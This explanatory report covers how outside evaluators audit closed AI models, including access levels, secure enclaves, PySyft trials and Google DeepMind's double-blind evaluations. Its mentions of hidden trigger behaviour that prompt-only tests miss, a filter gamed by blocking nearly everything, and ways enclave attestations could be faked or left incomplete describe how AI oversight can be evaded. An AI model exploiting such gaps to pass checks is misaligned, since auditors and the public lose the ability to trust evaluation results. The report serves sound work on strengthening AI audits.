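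| AL3, "white-box" | See and change its internal activity; fine-tune it towards goals they define; inspect the filters directly | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal test reports | Models whose release depends on the results, or cases where privacy tools can protect the access |

Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to have at least 20 business days for the first two levels and more for the third, compared with the week or less they had with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a long evaluation, however, the company may keep changing the model and release something rather different from what the evaluators saw. A proof of the model's version would reveal the change, but someone would still have to judge whether it mattered.

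Even AL1 gives much more access than an ordinary customer gets. It may still be too little, because tests that use only prompts and answers have proved unreliable at finding hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already provide AL2. AL3 is more experimental. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its value came from openly released models.

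They see secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs as possible ways to give evaluators deep access without exposing secrets. But the tools probably have to become faster on large computations and easier to operate before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time. At AL2, where the security risks are smaller, Charnock and colleagues count enclaves, APIs and confidentiality agreements among the safeguards that companies can already use.

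In one case they mention, OpenAI assured the evaluation group METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own internal results. OpenAI revealed almost nothing else about those results, much as structured transparency would recommend. But it gave no proof, so METR had to take its word for it.

In a paper published by the London defence think tank RUSI in May 2026, Hurel and colleagues adopt these three levels and examine the security risks of each. They cover evaluation companies and independent researchers who test closed models, but not government regulators. Google supported the project, which drew on 39 experts, including people from the leading AI companies. The main result is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access adds to each security risk. Permission to change a model's internals is rated the most dangerous. Sending prompts and receiving answers is among the safest,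 but still carries a medium risk of model theft through distillation. The ratings are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats behind them are hypothetical.

Hurel and colleagues match each risk with safeguards, but do not try to define how much access is enough. Many of the safeguards are ordinary security practice, such as passwords that expire when the evaluation ends. The technical measures they say developers should provide include privacy-enhancing technologies: secure enclaves when evaluators work with the weights, confidential systems for running the model, and differential privacy for data. All of these protect the company from the evaluator or from someone who has stolen the evaluator's login. An enclave could also prove to the evaluator which model had answered, but the list of safeguards does not include this use.

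## What trials of private audits have shown

OpenMined has built working software for private audits and tried it with social media companies, Anthropic and Google. The software is built around PySyft, an open-source Python library. An outside researcher uses PySyft to send a question, written as code, to a company's server. If the company approves the code, the server runs it, and the researcher sees only the result.

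In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025), Beers and Toner describe the first two trials and conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for keeping researchers out. Most accounts of the trials come from people with ties to the software. OpenMined builds it, and Bluemke wrote for OpenMined. Beers and Toner are at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In its post *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, OpenMined thanks the center for early support and names Toner among the people who guided the project.

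### The Christchurch Call study

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the attack on Facebook. A government report later found that online content had helped to radicalise him. The leaders of New Zealand and France responded with the Christchurch Call, in which governments and internet companies promised to work against terrorist content online. They also agreed to examine whether recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees next, push people towards it.

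Outsiders could study that only with records that the platforms keep private. In September 2022 the Call announced a project to build the tools. RNZ (2022) reported that the project would take nine months and cost about US$1.5 million, with New Zealand and Microsoft funding it and Twitter supporting the development. Bluemke and colleagues cited the project six months later, when they expected the audits to take place at Twitter and Microsoft.

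The study ended in November 2023 with a different pair of platforms, Microsoft's LinkedIn and the French video site Dailymotion. Beers and Toner mention a similar collaboration with Twitter, but OpenMined's entry on the UK government's website lists only LinkedIn and Dailymotion.

The trials also produced findings about private systems without testing the project's original concern, which was whether algorithms lead people towards terrorist material. According to OpenMined's *New Research Shows Promise for Safe, Secure & Private Auditing*, researchers studied how LinkedIn spreads job adverts across industries and how Dailymotion's algorithms treat suggestive videos. They found that the top 10 per cent of Dailymotion's videos received 75 per cent of its recommendations, while LinkedIn spread its recommendations more evenly. Dailymotion did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

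Dailymotion first loaded a table onto a PySyft server. The table linked each video's title and tags to a measure of how strongly the algorithm had recommended it. The researchers received invented data in the same format, so they could write and test their code without seeing real records. They then submitted the code with an explanation of what they wanted to learn. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and let the code run on the real table.

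LinkedIn's table had about 70 million rows, each recording the top post in one user's feed during one session. According to OpenDP, a project that makes differential privacy software, LinkedIn required the researchers to use differential privacy, and it set their privacy budgets, the limits on total ε. Four outside researchers took part across the two platforms, and the first collected basic statistics for the others to build on.

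The study achieved input privacy by keeping the records on the companies' servers, and output privacy by using differential privacy. It had neither input nor output verification, so the researchers had to trust that each company had loaded complete, genuine records and had run their code unchanged. Flow governance was one-sided, since the company alone decided which questions to allow. Beers and Toner suggest that future versions could stop a company from deleting awkward records or swapping an audited model for another, but nobody tested this. The researchers also couldn't test an algorithm on new inputs, because they had only logs of what it had already done.

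According to the Paris Peace Forum's *a technical solution for algo transparency* (2025), the participants planned to turn the project into a global research network in future phases.

### The UK AI Safety Institute pilot

In 2024 OpenMined ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The pilot simulated a harder arrangement, in which the government has secret questions about biology and the company has a secret model.

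In *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report testing a real enclave with public stand-ins for the secret model and test set. The model was GPT-2, which is small, long outdated and free for anyone to download. The test set was five rows from CAMEL-bio, a public collection of biology questions and answers. The enclave combined an NVIDIA H100, the first graphics chip to support this kind of protection, with an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

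Each side ran its own PySyft server, which held its asset and a mock version. A researcher wrote the evaluation using the mock versions and submitted it with rules about how it could run and who would get the result. Staff on both sides read the code and signed it. They could also use services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the enclave's signed record of its software. The two servers then sent the model and the questions to the enclave over encrypted connections. The enclave ran the test, sent the result to the researcher and shut down.

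The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. (Beers and Toner give a much looser figure for the run, "under two hours".) The short run is weak evidence about large models, because the test had only five questions. The other 27 minutes are more informative, because people needed that long to agree on a test of public material. They would probably need much longer if the material were secret.

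The pilot went further than the Christchurch study in two ways. Both parties had to approve the code, so they shared flow governance, and the enclave provided output verification by producing proof that it had run only the approved code. Its input privacy was only partial, because Anthropic could read the evaluation code and the researcher could see the model's architecture. Output privacy consisted of a rule about who received the result. Input verification mattered little because the pilot used a public model, but in a real audit AISI would want proof that Anthropic had loaded the model it sells.

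Bluemke, by then at Anthropic, appears in the acknowledgements but is not an author. OpenMined has since conceded that the pilot missed its central milestone of protecting two organisations' actual secrets.

### Why evaluators need secrecy too

Most work on outside access tries to protect the company. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that evaluators need protection as well, and that current arrangements give them very little. They define the problem using sets. P_M is the information that the model's owner wants to hide from the evaluator, and R_E is the information that the evaluator needs from the owner. P_E and R_M are the evaluator's secrets and the owner's needs. A mutual privacy problem exists when

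P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

Each side needs something that the other wants to keep private. An evaluator may need to see a model's internal activity, which could help someone copy the model. The owner may want to be sure that the evaluator is staying within agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator's prompts, but that reveals the test.

Test questions can end up in a model's training data even when nobody means to cheat. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some questions are also dangerous in themselves, such as those containing details of cyberattacks. A company that knows how an evaluator keeps score can also raise its score without improving its system. For example, if the evaluator counts only the harmful requests that a filter catches, the company can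 score well by blocking nearly everything.

Evaluators usually work through the company's API, which lets the company record every prompt. Some companies offer not to keep this data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get that option or could check that the company honours it. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, therefore tried OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back their fully private set. Evaluators also have little leverage to ask for better terms, because the company takes part voluntarily and can withdraw. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly designed legal requirement could reverse this imbalance and put model security at risk.

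Secrecy can lower the quality of an evaluation. Other experts can't easily check a hidden test, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators, and that tests on less sensitive subjects could be more open. Secrecy also limits help from developers, who know their own models best. After an early outside audit, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues think that independence may be worth this loss, particularly if the company gives evaluators more information about the model. That seems right for a fixed set of questions, but less clear for an open-ended search, where a hint from the developer could save weeks.

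They consider three ways to protect both sides. The first is to have a neutral intermediary watch the whole evaluation and tell each party what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the company has to give up some control and both parties have to trust the intermediary, which raises the recursive oversight problem again.

Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics, so they require the least trust. But the existing schemes for AI audits assume that the company can see the whole test, and Bucknall and colleagues knew of no work on proving that an API's operator isn't recording prompts. The proofs are also very slow. Gloria Z puts the slowdown at several orders of magnitude when a proof has to show that an answer came from a particular model. Even with a 1,000-fold slowdown, a one-hour test would take about six weeks.

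Enclaves add far less overhead, below 5 per cent on the H100 by NVIDIA's own figures, but both parties have to trust the companies that make the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that would also let both parties confirm that only the final result had left the device.

### Google's double-blind evaluations

On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced the first evaluations in which both the developer and the evaluators had real secrets to protect. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) present them as a way to keep test questions from Google without giving evaluators the model. The evaluations used Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model whose weights Google keeps private. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested it with prompts that the industry group MLCommons had held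 in reserve and never shown to any model. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

The procedure resembled the 2024 pilot's, except that PySyft let the company black out parts of the code. Each party normally reads all the code to make sure that none of it can send secrets out, but a company's code for running its model is itself secret. The enclave therefore checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data anywhere.

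This did not fully work for Gemini. The model depends on Google's own functions, and replacing them with open-source ones was too large a job for the project, so some of the code was neither open to inspection nor limited to the approved list. According to Trask and colleagues, AVERI knew and accepted this. They also report that outsiders can't rebuild an identical copy of the enclave's operating system from its source code, which would be the surest way to check it. The parties also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the proof of what ran.

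An enclave's protection depends on the cloud provider and the chip maker not colluding. In this trial, Google was the cloud provider, but it also owned the model and had the most to gain from seeing the questions. The announcement's statement that Google "cannot see" the prompts therefore depends partly on trust in Google. The arrangement is still a clear improvement on an ordinary API, where a routine log would be enough to expose the questions.

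Output privacy was looser than in the invented audit because AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's answers themselves. Seeing the answers also made the test more useful to them. Input verification remained weak, as Trask and colleagues describe no step in which AVERI could match the weights in the enclave to the model that customers use. Hiding the questions also doesn't stop a company from testing many versions and publishing the best score, as one lab did with 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of models.

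The technical report gives no scores for Gemini, so it provides evidence about the procedure but not about the model's safety. The test ran on a single H100 chip, but the largest models need many linked chips. Trask and colleagues list protected clusters as the next step.

Other organisations are working on similar methods. MLCommons has tested encrypted medical imaging models inside Google's enclaves. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a joint research project between OpenMined and the US government's AI testing centre. The project will inform voluntary standards.

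### How far to trust an enclave

Gloria Z argues that auditors could build on enclave technology that companies already pay for. Apple, WhatsApp and Google use enclaves in AI products to show customers that the companies can't read their data, so they need the technology to be secure and easy to check. Newer enclaves can also run ordinary software, whereas older ones needed specially written programs.

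Most objections to enclaves concern things that only the chip makers can check. Trust in an enclave's signed statement depends on the secret key inside the chip and the certificate that authenticates it, which a few firms, mainly Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, control. Anyone who has access to the keys or can certify new ones could in principle sign a false statement about any software. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing hardware the biggest problem. Some Chromebooks already use open chip designs, but manufacturing is still opaque.

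The signed statement can also be true but incomplete. It has to cover every setting that affects how the program behaves, and Gloria Z thinks leaving one out may be the most likely way for the system to fail. The statement covers only one enclave, so it can't show what else a company is running on the same machine. It also doesn't show that the approved code is free of mistakes.

How much these weaknesses matter depends on who might cheat. Gloria Z considers a treaty between states, where the inspected country owns the building, can physically handle the chips and may have influence over the firm that made them. Designers built enclaves mainly to resist software attacks, so enclaves may well be inadequate against such a country. A company that wants a better score has less power and more to lose if caught, so an enclave run by a cloud provider with no stake in the result seems a reasonable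 risk for a commercial audit. Tests containing weapons secrets call for more caution, because a government can't take the secrets back once they leak.

### Who can make a company agree

In both trials that Beers and Toner describe, the company could veto any question. Privacy technology makes it less risky to agree, but a company that fears an embarrassing answer can still refuse. Beers and Toner therefore want lawmakers to protect auditors from lawsuits and account suspensions, and to back important research that companies would rather decline. They point to the proposed Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to give internal information to researchers whose projects the US National Science Foundation had vetted.

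The trials suggest that reaching agreement is now the main obstacle to simple tests of small models. Trask and colleagues came to the same view after the Google pilot, where legal agreements and code review caused more delay than computing. The technology itself still limits tests of the largest models and evaluators' ability to examine a model's internal workings. Beers and Toner's claim that companies have no conclusive excuses left is therefore too broad. Even with a small model and a willing partner, Google could not make all of its code checkable.

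A legal duty doesn't guarantee a good audit either. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits every year. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Srba, 2026) examined the published reports and found that auditors' approaches and results varied significantly, and that auditors lacked methods advanced enough to assess complex algorithms.

Illinois will soon try something similar with AI developers. Its law SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster. These developers can't simply decline to be audited, but how much the auditors learn will still depend on the access they get.

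The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, as the publication Transformer reported in December 2026 in *The strongest AI bills yet*. These evaluators could potentially see far more than any of these trials allowed, and they would depend less on enclaves. The arrangement would require companies to trust the evaluators with their secrets and the public to trust them to report what they found.
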